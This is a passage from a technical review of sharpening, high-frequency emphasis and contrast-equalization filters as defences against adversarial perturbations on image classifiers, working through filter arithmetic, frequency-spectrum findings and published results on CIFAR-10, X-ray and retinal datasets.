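and clip the result to the valid pixel range. K is a 3 × 3 grid of weights called a Laplacian kernel, with 8 at the centre and −1 in the other eight places. The symbol ∗ means convolution: centring the grid on each pixel in turn, multiplying the pixels by the weights they lie under and adding up the products. The weights sum to zero, so a uniform area gives zero and passes through unchanged.

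On a checkerboard of ±1, a raised pixel has four raised neighbours at its corners and four lowered ones at its sides. Their contributions cancel, so K ∗ x is 8. With α = 0.25, the largest value Liang and Pun tested, the pixel becomes 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3, a gain of 3. On vertical stripes one pixel wide, a raised pixel has two raised neighbours and six lowered ones, so K ∗ x is 8 − 2 + 6 = 12 and the gain is 4. On stripes two pixels wide, the gain is 2.5.

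This filter is equivalent to unsharp masking with a plain 3 × 3 average as the blur and an amount of 9α, because eight times a pixel minus the sum of its eight neighbours equals nine times the difference between the pixel and the average of the block. At α = 0.25 the amount is 2.25. The stripes' gain of 4 exceeds 1 + 2.25 because the average reverses one-pixel stripes at a third of their strength, so subtracting it from the original gives a difference a third larger than the original stripes.

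The kernel's sign needs checking because many textbooks define the Laplacian with a negative centre. The University of Winnipeg's course notes, *Digital Image Processing* (2022), therefore subtract it from the image. Adding a kernel with −8 at the centre would change the stripes' gain from 4 to 1 − 3 = −2, which reverses fine detail instead of sharpening it.

### High-frequency emphasis

High-frequency emphasis sets the gains directly: it multiplies each wave by a chosen factor and then converts the result back into pixels. The factor in the University of Winnipeg notes is

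k₁ + k₂ · H, where H = 1 − exp(−D² ÷ 2D₀²)

D is a wave's distance from the centre of the Fourier image, where the uniform component is. H is a Gaussian high-pass filter, which rises from 0 at the centre towards 1 for fine detail. The cutoff D₀ sets how quickly it rises, and H is 0.39 when D equals D₀. The constant k₁ is the gain on uniform areas, and the gain approaches k₁ + k₂ for the finest patterns.

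A high-pass filter alone would remove the overall brightness of each region, so areas of different grey would look the same, as the University of São Paulo's *Image Enhancement* page shows. Adding k₁ restores those differences.

With k₁ = 1, the filter is Gaussian unsharp masking with an amount of k₂. For a square image N pixels wide, a cutoff of D₀ corresponds to a blur width of σ = N ÷ (2πD₀). On a 224 × 224 image, a cutoff of 40 gives a σ of 0.9 pixels and a cutoff of 10 gives 3.6 pixels, so a lower cutoff boosts a wider range of detail. At the same cutoff, σ doubles if the image is twice as wide or is padded to twice its width before the transform, as is commonly done to keep opposite borders from affecting each other. A published cutoff is therefore hard to reproduce without knowing the image size and the padding.

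The Winnipeg notes apply k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 0.75 and a cutoff of 40 to a chest X-ray. These values reduce a uniform shift of one grey level to half a level and amplify a ±1 checkerboard to ±1.25. Relative to overall brightness, the checkerboard becomes 2.5 times as strong, the same increase that unsharp masking gives with an amount of 1.5.

The related term "high-boost filtering" has more than one meaning. The Winnipeg notes use it for unsharp masking with an amount above 1. *Image Edge Enhancement for Effective Image Classification* (Bu, Lazarou and Stathaki) defines it as A times the image minus a blurred copy, and gives 1.15 and 1.2 as common values of A. With A = 1.15, this darkens a uniform area from level 120 to 18. The two definitions agree when A is 2 and the amount is 1.

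### The equalization step

Halving the gain on broad areas compresses the image into a narrow range of greys, so histogram equalization often follows to spread them out again. It normally applies one brightness mapping to the whole image, with no clip limit to restrict the gain at grey levels that hold many pixels. If the emphasised image fills 80 levels evenly, equalization multiplies differences by about 3.2, and the checkerboard that had grown to ±1.25 reaches about ±4. At a level that holds 5% of the pixels, the gain is nearly 13.

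Equalization works from the ranking of pixels by brightness, so only the ratio of k₁ to k₂ matters. Doubling both hardly changes the final image, apart from rounding and clipping. A uniform brightness shift also disappears, because it doesn't change the ranking.

Jung et al. (2015) found that plain histogram equalization after high-frequency emphasis made chest X-rays so bright that details vanished. To prevent this, they made dark pixels darker and bright pixels brighter before equalizing. Another option would be to replace plain equalization with CLAHE, which would limit the gain.

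Neha and colleagues give a looser formula, in which they add the high-pass filter to the original image and multiply the sum by "Histogram_Equalization". Read literally, the formula adds the same fixed pattern to every image, which would not sharpen anything. Equalization is also an operation on an image, so the sum can't be multiplied by it. They probably added the high-pass-filtered image to the original and then equalized the sum, though the formula alone isn't enough to confirm this. That would correspond to k₁ = k₂ = 1, with a highest gain of 2 before equalization.

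### Halos, clipping and noise

Too much sharpening leaves bright and dark rims, called halos, along strong edges. For example, at an edge between areas at levels 100 and 140, a radius of 5 and an amount of 4 lower the last dark pixel to about 26 and raise the first bright one to about 214. The rims fade over roughly ten pixels. According to the documentation for the analysis library PhenoTypic, software can mistake such rims for separate objects in photographs of microbe colonies. A classifier trained on unsharpened images might make a similar mistake. A smaller radius narrows the rims, and a smaller amount makes them fainter.

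Sharpening pushes some pixels past the ends of the brightness scale. With an amount of 4, a pixel at 230 that is ten levels brighter than its blurred surroundings would reach 270, so the software clips it to 255. Clipping can hide a perturbation, because the pixel stays at 255 even if the attack changed it slightly, but it erases real detail in the same way. Counting the pixels at exactly 0 and 255 in clean images, before and after filtering, shows how much detail the chosen settings destroy.

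Some sharpening code doesn't clip out-of-range pixel values. The medical-imaging library ITK clips by default, but with that option off, values too large for an 8-bit image wrap around, so 260 becomes 4. The usual sign of wrapping is black specks inside the brightest areas. The same fault can appear in any program that converts the sharpened image to 8 bits without first limiting its range.

Grain in smooth areas means the filter is amplifying noise. With an amount of 4, a wide blur makes independent pixel noise about five times stronger, and even a blur with a σ of 1 makes it about 4.5 times stronger. Jung and co-authors describe adding a Laplacian image as a way to suppress noise, but with the sign used for sharpening, it amplifies noise. The University of Edinburgh page shows a noisy photograph of a face getting visibly noisier under the unsharp filter.

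Some of the grain can come from rounding in the software. If a program stores the blurred copy as whole grey levels, the filter multiplies the rounding errors by the sharpening amount. In the San Diego tutorial, an amount of 5 produced false fine stripes in a noise-free test image. Keeping the blurred copy in floating point and rounding only the final image avoids most of these artefacts.

Many programs offer a threshold to protect smooth areas. The version in Albumentations sharpens a pixel only if it differs from its blurred surroundings by more than the threshold, which is 15 grey levels in the example code. A perturbation of eight levels on a flat area is therefore not amplified. But the output jumps at the threshold. With an amount of 4, a pixel 15 levels above its surroundings is unchanged, while one 16 levels above gains another 64, so an attack that raises the pixel by one level can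 raise the output by 65. ITK's formula subtracts the threshold from the difference before multiplying, so the same change raises the output by only five.

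## Choosing whether to boost or suppress fine detail

Unsharp masking and high-frequency emphasis strengthen fine detail, but many filter defences suppress it. *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposes removing high frequencies before classification, while Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, propose adding them. Both approaches have a plausible rationale and some experimental support. The better choice for a classifier depends on which frequencies the perturbation occupies and which ones the classifier relies on.

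### The spectrum of a perturbation

In *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019) compared how energy (squared amplitude) was distributed across frequencies in 5,000 images from an e-commerce competition and in PGD perturbations computed for the same images. Most of the images' energy was at low frequencies, while the perturbations' energy was spread almost evenly. The result on CIFAR-10 was similar.

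A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies has most of that energy in fine detail, because there are more fine waves than coarse ones. The Fourier transform of a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 components. A filter that keeps only those within eight steps of the centre, horizontally and vertically, keeps 17 × 17 = 289 of them. It removes about 72% of the energy of such a perturbation but little of a typical photograph's, which is the main argument for blurring.

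*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) also found that PGD perturbations had a nearly even spectrum on an ordinarily trained network. On an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies, as natural images do. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacked images differ from clean ones mainly at high frequencies. The findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues divided the attacked images' spectrum by that of the clean images. Clean images have so little energy at high frequencies that even an evenly spread perturbation stands out there.

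The spectrum also depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), perturbations made using an image generator had their energy close to zero frequency, while attacks that worked directly on pixels spread it to higher frequencies. *TESSER* (2025) measured perturbations computed on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. The high-frequency share was 53–56% for one existing attack and 45–47% for an attack with an added smoothing step. These shares come from a logarithmic spectrum, so they are not directly comparable with the 72% above. An attacker who expects a blur can therefore choose a perturbation that mostly passes through it.

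### Results from suppressing fine detail

Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that filter every image before classifying it. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, kept 225 of the 1,024 frequency components and lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%. A high-pass filter removed only about 6% of the components and lowered clean accuracy to 93.8%. It removed the uniform component and all the waves, coarse or fine, that vary only horizontally or only vertically.

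They tested these networks on 15 ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, but not on adversarial examples. Average accuracy was 77.3% with no filter, 83.0% with the low-pass filter and 67.5% with the high-pass filter. The low-pass filter raised accuracy on one kind of noise from 67.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it on foggy images from 90.0% to 81.9%, since fog mostly alters low frequencies.

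Yin and colleagues did not expect low-pass filtering to stop a determined attacker. When they added single waves to images, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who searched only the low frequencies should therefore still find perturbations that work.

Convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, filter the image with small kernels learned in training. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) found CIFAR-10 images that a network labelled correctly from their high frequencies alone but wrongly from their low frequencies. People can barely see the high-frequency versions, while the low-frequency versions look almost like the originals. If a network relies on detail that people cannot see, an attacker can change that detail without anyone noticing.

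To reduce this reliance, Wang and colleagues smoothed the kernels in the first layer by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of the sum of its eight neighbours. With ρ = 1, this roughly amounts to blurring the image with a 3 × 3 average and multiplying the result by nine. At a budget of about eight grey levels, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, still below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Part of that loss may come from the ninefold scaling, because they did not retrain the network. An adversarially trained network in the same experiment reached 40.3% under PGD and 70.7% on clean images.

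Zhang and colleagues had more success by training the classifier with the filter in place. Their module sets every Fourier component outside a central square to zero. They entered it in the 2019 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, which awarded no points for a wrong label and more points for a correct label when the perturbation was larger. An undefended network scored 2.0, one with adversarial training 10.0, one with the filter 15.0, and one with both 19.1. An ensemble of several such networks came fifth with 19.8, and the winner scored 20.1.

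The attacks in that challenge were black-box, so the scores do not show what would happen if an attacker included the filter when computing the adversarial examples. This would be easy, because Zhang and colleagues made the filter differentiable so that they could train through it.

Chen and colleagues tested low-pass filters of every width on PGD images whose pixels had been changed by up to eight grey levels. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to around 40% as the filter let through more detail, then fell to zero as the finest detail returned. On clean images, accuracy kept rising to its normal level. The best low-pass filter therefore recovered fewer than half of the labels, even though the attacker had not accounted for the filter.

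Vision transformers, by contrast, began to lose accuracy on attacked images while the filter was still passing only low and middle frequencies. Even when it passed only low frequencies, their accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also lost accuracy from changes at low and middle frequencies. Blurring is therefore a less promising defence for both types of model.

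Low-pass filtering also discards detail that helps to identify the object, and no later step can restore it. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) identifies this as a problem common to earlier attempts to filter the input. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, networks were trained and tested on severely high-pass-filtered photographs, which keep only fine detail. The networks classified more than 50% of them correctly, although people could hardly see anything in the images.

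### Results from keeping edges or adding detail

The opposite approach relies on shape. People recognise objects largely by their outlines, and a perturbation of a few grey levels hardly changes a strong outline. *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a branch that finds edges and reduces them to a binary map, which the classifier uses alongside its ordinary features.

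A sharpening filter amplifies every small variation, whereas an edge detector with a threshold ignores variations that produce a weak response. The standard Sobel detector subtracts the three pixels on one side of a point from the three on the other, giving double weight to the middle pair. A vertical edge of 40 grey levels therefore produces a response of 4 × 40 = 160. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can raise one side and lower the other, which changes the response by up to 4 × 16 = 64. With a threshold of 80, the attacker cannot erase that edge or create one in a flat area. But the attacker can raise the response of a faint 12-level edge from 48 to 112, and can switch edges of between about 4 and 36 levels on or off.

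In Ding and colleagues' tests, the edge branch raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.6% to 45.6% under FGSM, but only from 1.9% to 8.1% under an eight-step PGD attack. A second network went from 0.5% to 1.0% under PGD and lost almost five points of clean accuracy. The measured robustness also depended on how they computed the attack. A threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training needs a substitute. The first network kept 64.2% accuracy when they used the same substitute to compute FGSM, but 44.4% when they let no gradient through the threshold, so about 20 points of its apparent robustness came from using a poor gradient in the attack.

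Other designs rely on edges more heavily. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial* (2021) trains a classifier on edges alone, which improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. It also introduces a more robust edge detector, because perturbations can corrupt the output of ordinary ones. Li, Du and Xu (2024), in *Harnessing Edge Information for Improved Robustness in Vision Transformers*, feed edge features into the middle layers of an existing network and report better robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. Both methods train a new component to use the edges, whereas a sharpening filter strengthens both edges and noise in the image and leaves the classifier unchanged.

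Mustafa and colleagues came closer to a pure enhancement filter. They first applied wavelet denoising, which splits an image into patterns of different sizes and positions and shrinks the faint ones towards zero. They then doubled the image's width and height using a super-resolution network, which had learned from photographs to add plausible detail. They did not change the classifier.

The tests used 5,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. With one network, Inception v3, the defence raised accuracy from 30.5% to 79.7% under FGSM with a budget of ten grey levels, and from 11.4% to 96.2% under an iterative version of FGSM. Accuracy on clean images was 97.0% with the defence. Super-resolution produced most of the gain, reaching 73.3% on its own under the ten-level FGSM attack, compared with 32.7% for denoising alone.

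Much of the recovery in accuracy probably came from showing the classifier the image at a different size from the one the attacker had used, rather than from the added high-frequency detail that Mustafa and colleagues credit. When they tested plain enlargement on another set of photographs, repeating each pixel to double the width and height raised accuracy under iterative FGSM from 10.1% to 86.4%, even though repeating pixels adds no new information about the scene.

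Enlarging the image in this way and then shrinking it should return the original. Yet accuracy rose from 1.0% to 43.0% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, but fell from 23.1% to 16.8% under ten-level FGSM. Rounding or small resizing errors may have undone DeepFool's changes, which are only just large enough to work.

The defence was much weaker against an attacker who knew about it. Accuracy under iterative FGSM was 90.1% when the attacker ignored the denoising and super-resolution, and 30.7% when the attacker had complete knowledge of them. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, later retested the same combination on 1,000 photographs with a different network. Their figures for accuracy under PGD, by budget in grey levels, are as follows:

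| Defence | Clean | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 63.7% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.1% |
| Denoising and super-resolution | 74.2% | 43.8% | 27.6% | 14.9% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 45.4% | 45.3% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 44.8% |

JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail, did better than super-resolution at every budget. The attacks were probably non-adaptive, because the adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy even at the largest budget, as would happen if the perturbations were made for the undefended network. Super-resolution therefore seems to have failed even against an attacker who did not know about it. Mustafa and colleagues' iterative attacks may have been weaker than PGD, which would explain part of the gap.

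### Why a linear filter cannot separate image from perturbation

Gaussian blurring, unsharp masking with a Gaussian blur, and high-frequency emphasis without equalization are all linear filters. Write X(f) for the image's strength at frequency f, Δ(f) for the perturbation's strength and G(f) for the filter's gain. The output is

G(f) · [X(f) + Δ(f)] = G(f) · X(f) + G(f) · Δ(f)

At each frequency, the filter multiplies the image and the perturbation by the same gain, so their ratio doesn't change. If the gain is zero, both disappear.

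The ratio of their total energies can still change. Take an image with one coarse wave of strength 40 and one fine wave of strength 2, and a perturbation with a strength of 2 at both frequencies:

| Filter | Coarse wave: image, perturbation | Fine wave: image, perturbation | Image energy ÷ perturbation energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 2 | 2, 2 | about 200 |
| Blur, fine gain 0.1 | 40, 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | about 400 |
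| Sharpening, fine gain 5 | 40, 2 | 10, 10 | about 16 |

Blurring doubles the overall ratio of image to perturbation because it weakens fine detail, where the perturbation is relatively strong. Sharpening amplifies fine detail and so lowers the overall ratio. Both leave the ratio for each wave unchanged, at 20 for the coarse wave and 1 for the fine one.

Whether the change in the total helps depends on the classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each frequency by a weight W(f) and adds up the results, so putting a filter in front of it is the same as changing its weights to W(f) · G(f). If the classifier gives the coarse wave a weight of 1 and the fine wave a weight of 5, the image adds 40 + 10 = 50 to the sum and the perturbation adds up to 2 + 10 = 12, which is 24% of the image's contribution. Blurring lowers this to 7%, and sharpening raises it to 58%. If the classifier gave the fine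 wave no weight, the figure would be 5% with either filter or none.

Retraining can cancel this effect. If the filter's gain is above zero everywhere, dividing each weight of a linear classifier by the gain restores its original outputs. Deep networks are not linear, and training may not find that solution, but the filtered image still contains everything the attacker added.

Clipping and rounding destroy information. If blurring weakens a fine perturbation on a flat area from ±2 to ±0.2 grey levels, rounding to whole levels removes it, along with any image detail of the same strength. Sharpening makes rounding less likely to remove the perturbation, though clipping at black and white may remove part of it.

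The equal-ratio rule does not apply to nonlinear filters. Wavelet denoising can remove a faint perturbation while keeping a strong edge, and a super-resolution network can use what it learned from other photographs. CLAHE is also nonlinear, but it still stretches both faint image detail and the perturbation.

When sharpening is linear and causes little clipping, recovery most likely comes from the change in the classifier's gradient, which an adaptive attacker can allow for.

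### How much of the perturbation a filter would have to remove

To estimate the best that denoising could achieve, Niu and colleagues removed parts of the perturbation directly and left the image untouched. A real filter cannot do this, because it receives only the sum of the image and the perturbation. They used 10,000 photographs and a network with 79% accuracy on clean images.

They split each PGD perturbation into four wavelet bands. One band holds coarse variation, roughly stripes two pixels wide or wider, and the other three hold fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. They then removed selected bands and added the rest of the perturbation back to the clean image:

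| Part of the perturbation removed | Accuracy, budget 1 | Accuracy, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse band | 18% | 2% |
| Horizontal or vertical detail | 2% | 0% |
| Diagonal detail | 1% | 0% |
| Everything except diagonal detail | 72% | 70% |

Removing any single band left the attack almost fully effective. Diagonal detail alone did little damage, so the attack did not depend mainly on the finest patterns. When Niu and colleagues removed all three fine bands at once, the remaining coarse part was still a strong attack. Even a perfect low-pass filter that did no harm to the image would therefore have failed to restore normal accuracy.

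Erasing the changes at randomly chosen pixels helped just as little. With FGSM at a budget of eight, erasing 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model may explain this. In the earlier example, a fifth of the perturbation would still shift the classifier's total nearly 80 times as far as full-strength random noise.

### Measurements to make before choosing

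The first step is to measure the spectrum of the perturbations. This involves attacking a few hundred images on the classifier that will be used, saving them in the format the system will receive and subtracting the clean images. The Fourier transform of each difference then shows which frequencies hold the most energy. A plot of average energy per component can hide how much of the energy is at high frequencies, because the number of components grows with frequency. For example, a perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across components gives a flat line, but about 80% of its energy is above 1/4 cycle per pixel.

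The measurement should cover more than one attack. Yin and colleagues warn that a perturbation's statistics depend on how the attacker constructs it, and that this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks. The measurement should also include perturbations computed through the proposed filter, since these may shift to frequencies that the filter leaves alone or amplifies.

The defender also needs to measure the classifier's accuracy by frequency band. Chen and colleagues' low-pass test, which is easy to copy, filters the clean and attacked images at a series of widths and plots both accuracies. The clean curve shows how much each amount of blurring would reduce accuracy on clean images, and the peak of the attacked curve shows the most accuracy this kind of filter could recover from that attack.

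Low accuracy in this test can come from missing image detail as well as from the perturbation. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean original, and then did the reverse. Every test image then had a full range of frequencies, only some of which carried the perturbation. With an ordinary convolutional network, the middle and high frequencies of the attacked images caused most of the drop in accuracy.

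Yin and colleagues' heat map can be made without an attack, by adding one wave at a time to clean images and recording the error rate at each frequency. Their waves had a typical strength of about 32 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 18 on larger photographs, so a test for an attack budget of eight grey levels would require weaker waves.

The same method can test a sharpening filter before anyone builds it. Doubling the strength of one frequency band at a time, in both clean and attacked images, shows which bands the classifier can tolerate at higher contrast. Blurring is worth trying if most of the damage comes from bands that the classifier doesn't need on clean images. Sharpening is worth trying only if boosting a band improves accuracy on attacked images, even after the attacker recomputes the perturbation with the boost included.

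## Choosing when to apply the filter

A defender can apply an enhancement filter only at test time, using a classifier trained on unfiltered images, or during both training and testing. The defender can also filter stored images before an attacker can reach them. In the table, f is the filter, x the original image and δ the perturbation. C is a classifier trained on unfiltered images, and C′ is one trained on filtered images.

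| Placement | Attacker starts from | Filter acts on | Label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test time only | Original image | Attacked image | C(f(x + δ)) |
| Training and testing | Original image | Training images and attacked image | C′(f(x + δ)) |
| Stored images | Filtered image | Clean image | C(f(x) + δ) |

A linear filter applied at test time amplifies the image and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency. If the defender sharpens the stored image instead, the filter amplifies only the image, because the attacker adds the perturbation afterwards.

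The choice often depends on who handles the image first. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter prepares the file alone, so the defender cannot sharpen it before the attack. Filtering stored images suits images that the defender has first, such as hospital scans or photographs that a user is about to upload.

### Filtering at test time on an unchanged classifier

An operator can switch this kind of filter on or off, but using it can reduce the classifier's accuracy even without an attack, because the filtered images differ in contrast from the training images.

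Lin, Yoon and colleagues measured this loss on wrist X-rays in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (2026). Their classifier detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb. They took a network developed on 9,533 earlier X-rays, trained it further on 5,286 others and tested it on 640, of which 295 showed a fracture. A separate program located the bone, and they resized each crop to 240 × 240 pixels.

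The classifier labelled 92.0% of the unfiltered crops correctly. Lin and colleagues then applied OpenCV's CLAHE with an 8 × 8 grid and clip limits from 1 to 5, without retraining. They also tried other kinds of image damage, including Gaussian blur. The error counts below follow from the rates they report:

| Filter | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
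| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 1 | 88.8% | 50 | 22 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 2 | 82.5% | 96 | 16 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 3 | 79.5% | 121 | 10 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 4 | 78.1% | 134 | 6 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 5 | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 84.2% | 27 | 74 |

A clip limit of 2, a common setting, lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and even the mildest setting lowered it by more than three. All the additional errors were missed fractures, while false alarms became rarer. At a clip limit of 5, accuracy was still 77%, but the classifier missed 46% of the fractures.

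Blurring had the opposite effect. It tripled false alarms and left missed fractures almost unchanged, yet the classifier was about as accurate as it was with CLAHE at a clip limit of 2. Tests of filters on medical classifiers should therefore count false alarms and missed diagnoses separately.

Lin and colleagues suggest that CLAHE obscures the contrast along the fracture, which is often only a faint line. They advise using CLAHE only with networks trained on CLAHE images. The same applies if the imaging software has CLAHE built in, since an operator may not realise it is on.

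The study included no adversarial attacks, so it measured how much accuracy the filter loses on unattacked images but not how much it recovers on attacked ones. Suppose CLAHE with a clip limit of 2 lowers accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones. The filter then reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about 19% of the images the system receives. Few systems face attacks that often, although a single successful attack may do more harm than an ordinary error.

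The loss also occurs with ordinary photographs. In *IA-CLAHE*, Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues (2026) applied several enhancement methods to images before passing them to a fixed classifier for ten kinds of object. CLAHE with an 8 × 8 grid lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 66.8% on daytime photographs and from 50.1% to 47.1% on night-time ones. With a single tile covering the whole picture, daytime accuracy fell only to 77.7% and night-time accuracy rose to 52.2%.

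Otsuka and colleagues blame much of the damage on using the same clip limit everywhere, which exaggerates contrast in regions that were already well exposed. They instead use a small neural network to choose a clip limit for each tile. With the same 8 × 8 grid, accuracy was 78.7% by day and 58.9% at night. An operator who cannot retrain the classifier may therefore lose less accuracy with adaptive limits. However, Otsuka and colleagues did not test the method under attack, and a perturbation could alter the limits the network chooses, which cannot happen with a fixed limit.

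### Filtering in both training and testing

Training the classifier on filtered images removes the mismatch between training and test images. The network can adjust its weights to the new contrast and learn which strengthened details help identify the object. The attacker still perturbs the original image, and the filter still acts on the image and the perturbation together.

Retraining can raise clean accuracy above its original level. *Advanced cervical cancer classification* (2025) compares networks on original and CLAHE-enhanced images of cervical smears. ResNet34 improved from 76.7% on the originals to 84.2% with CLAHE. But two EfficientNet networks did best on the originals, so a defender can't assume that a particular classifier will benefit.

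A classifier trained on filtered images also needs the filter when it is used. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a network on CLAHE-enhanced photographs of the retina to grade eye damage from diabetes. They tested it on 1,744 photographs from another collection, with and without CLAHE. Leaving CLAHE out lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 58.0% and the share of more serious cases detected from 35.0% to 21.9%.

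The main metric was quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with specialists from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect) and penalises large disagreements most. It fell from 0.455 to 0.326. An operator could cause a similar loss by turning the filter off to save time, or by updating a library and unknowingly changing the clip limit.

Retraining also produces a new classifier, C′, and researchers have to attack C′ itself before claiming that the defence works. Because C′ has different weights, perturbations computed on C are only a transfer attack against it. Mądry and colleagues' network, which used no filter, scored about 14 points higher when the perturbations were computed on a separately trained copy than when they were computed on the network itself. A researcher who tests C′ with perturbations computed on C can wrongly attribute a similar gain to the filter.

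This concern applies to Neha and colleagues' chest X-ray classifiers, which they retrained on enhanced images. Two measurements would help to isolate the filter's contribution:

1. Compute the perturbations on C′ with the filter included, so that the attack follows the gradient of the system that will be in use.
2. Train a second copy of C on unfiltered images from different random starting weights, and test it on perturbations computed for the first copy. Under those perturbations, C′ has to beat the second copy before the filter deserves any credit.

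Comparing one model trained with the filter to one trained without it may not be enough to show whether the filter helps. Boumeshed and colleagues trained their grader four times with different random seeds, and its kappa on the outside photographs ranged from 0.327 to 0.455. That range is as wide as the drop from leaving out CLAHE. Training several copies with the filter and several without would show how much of an apparent gain is due to chance.

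### Sharpening stored images before an attack

Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who intercepts photographs on their way from a user to a website. The user changes each photograph slightly before sending it and discards the original. The method chooses these changes by repeatedly attacking the image with PGD and adjusting it to make the attack fail.

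On CIFAR-10, the method raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 51.7% to 81.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most eight grey levels. The attacker knew the classifier but treated the altered image as the original. The defender needed a trained classifier and had to calculate many gradients for every image.

Liang and Pun's *Fast Preemptive Robustification* replaces the search with one pass of Laplacian sharpening, which adds to each pixel α times its Laplacian response, a measure of its contrast with its eight neighbours. This needs no classifier or training and can run on an ordinary processor. The idea fits an earlier proposal, *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026), which estimates how easy an image is to attack from the strength of the texture in its main object. If texture affects how easily an attack succeeds,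 strengthening it beforehand might make the attack harder.

Liang and Pun's main evidence for the mechanism comes from comparing perturbations with the image's own Laplacian response. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. For perturbations averaged over ten models, the similarity had a magnitude of about 0.2, and they describe it as negative. For perturbations computed on a single model, it was close to zero.

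The sharpening kernel has 8 at its centre, so its response is positive where a pixel is brighter than its neighbours. A negative similarity therefore means that the shared part of the perturbations tends to darken such pixels and brighten those that are darker than their neighbours, much as a faint blur would. Sharpening does the opposite. Reversing the kernel's sign would make the similarity positive, but sharpening would still oppose the perturbation.

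A similarity of 0.2 is modest, since only 4% (0.2²) of the averaged perturbation's energy follows the Laplacian pattern. But it is far higher than chance would produce, because two patterns of 150,528 independent random values, the number in a 224 × 224 colour image, typically have a similarity of about 0.003.

Averaging probably makes the pattern visible because each perturbation combines a part that works on many models with a part specific to one. Averaging ten perturbations shrinks the unrelated parts to about a third of their size and leaves the shared part intact. A transfer attack relies on the shared part, so sharpening could plausibly weaken the attack. An attacker who has the target model can also use the part specific to that model, and the near-zero similarity for single models gives little reason to expect sharpening to counteract that part.

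### Why the order matters

A small example shows the difference between sharpening before and after an attack. A vertical line one pixel wide is 20 grey levels brighter than its flat background. The attack can change each pixel by at most eight levels, and it darkens the line by eight and brightens the columns on either side by eight. The sharpening uses α = 0.10.

| Order | Line's brightness above adjacent columns |
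|---|---|
| No attack, no sharpening | 20 |
| Attack only | 4 |
| Attack, then sharpening | about 5 |
| Sharpening only | 38 |
| Sharpening, then attack | 22 |

Sharpening before the attack raises the line's contrast to 38 levels, so the attack's 16-level reduction still leaves it slightly stronger than in the original. Sharpening after the attack helps little because only four levels of contrast remain to amplify. Raising α would strengthen the line more, but it would also amplify the rest of the perturbation.

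Liang and Pun sharpened clean images, attacked the sharpened versions and gave the results to classifiers without filtering them again. They tested only this favourable order, so their results do not show that it helps to sharpen an image at test time, after it has been attacked.

### Results for sharpened images

Liang and Pun computed the attacks on two source models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with budgets from 4 to 16 grey levels, and tested them on 17 target models. Sharpening reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, by an average of 12.7%. It lowered the success rate of targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from 10.7% to 4.1%. The targeted test was demanding in some respects, with a budget of 16 grey levels and 200 steps, but it covered only two target labels and eight target models.

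The paper's summary gives no starting rate for the 12.7% drop in attack success, so the figure could mean percentage points or a proportion of the original rate. If attacks had succeeded on 60% of images, the first would leave 47.3% and the second 52.4%. Percentage points are more likely, because in an example from the paper's first version, sharpening raised accuracy under attack from 41.3% to 56.0%. This gain of 14.7 points is close to the reported average, whereas the share of wrong labels fell by a quarter, from 58.7% to 44.0%.

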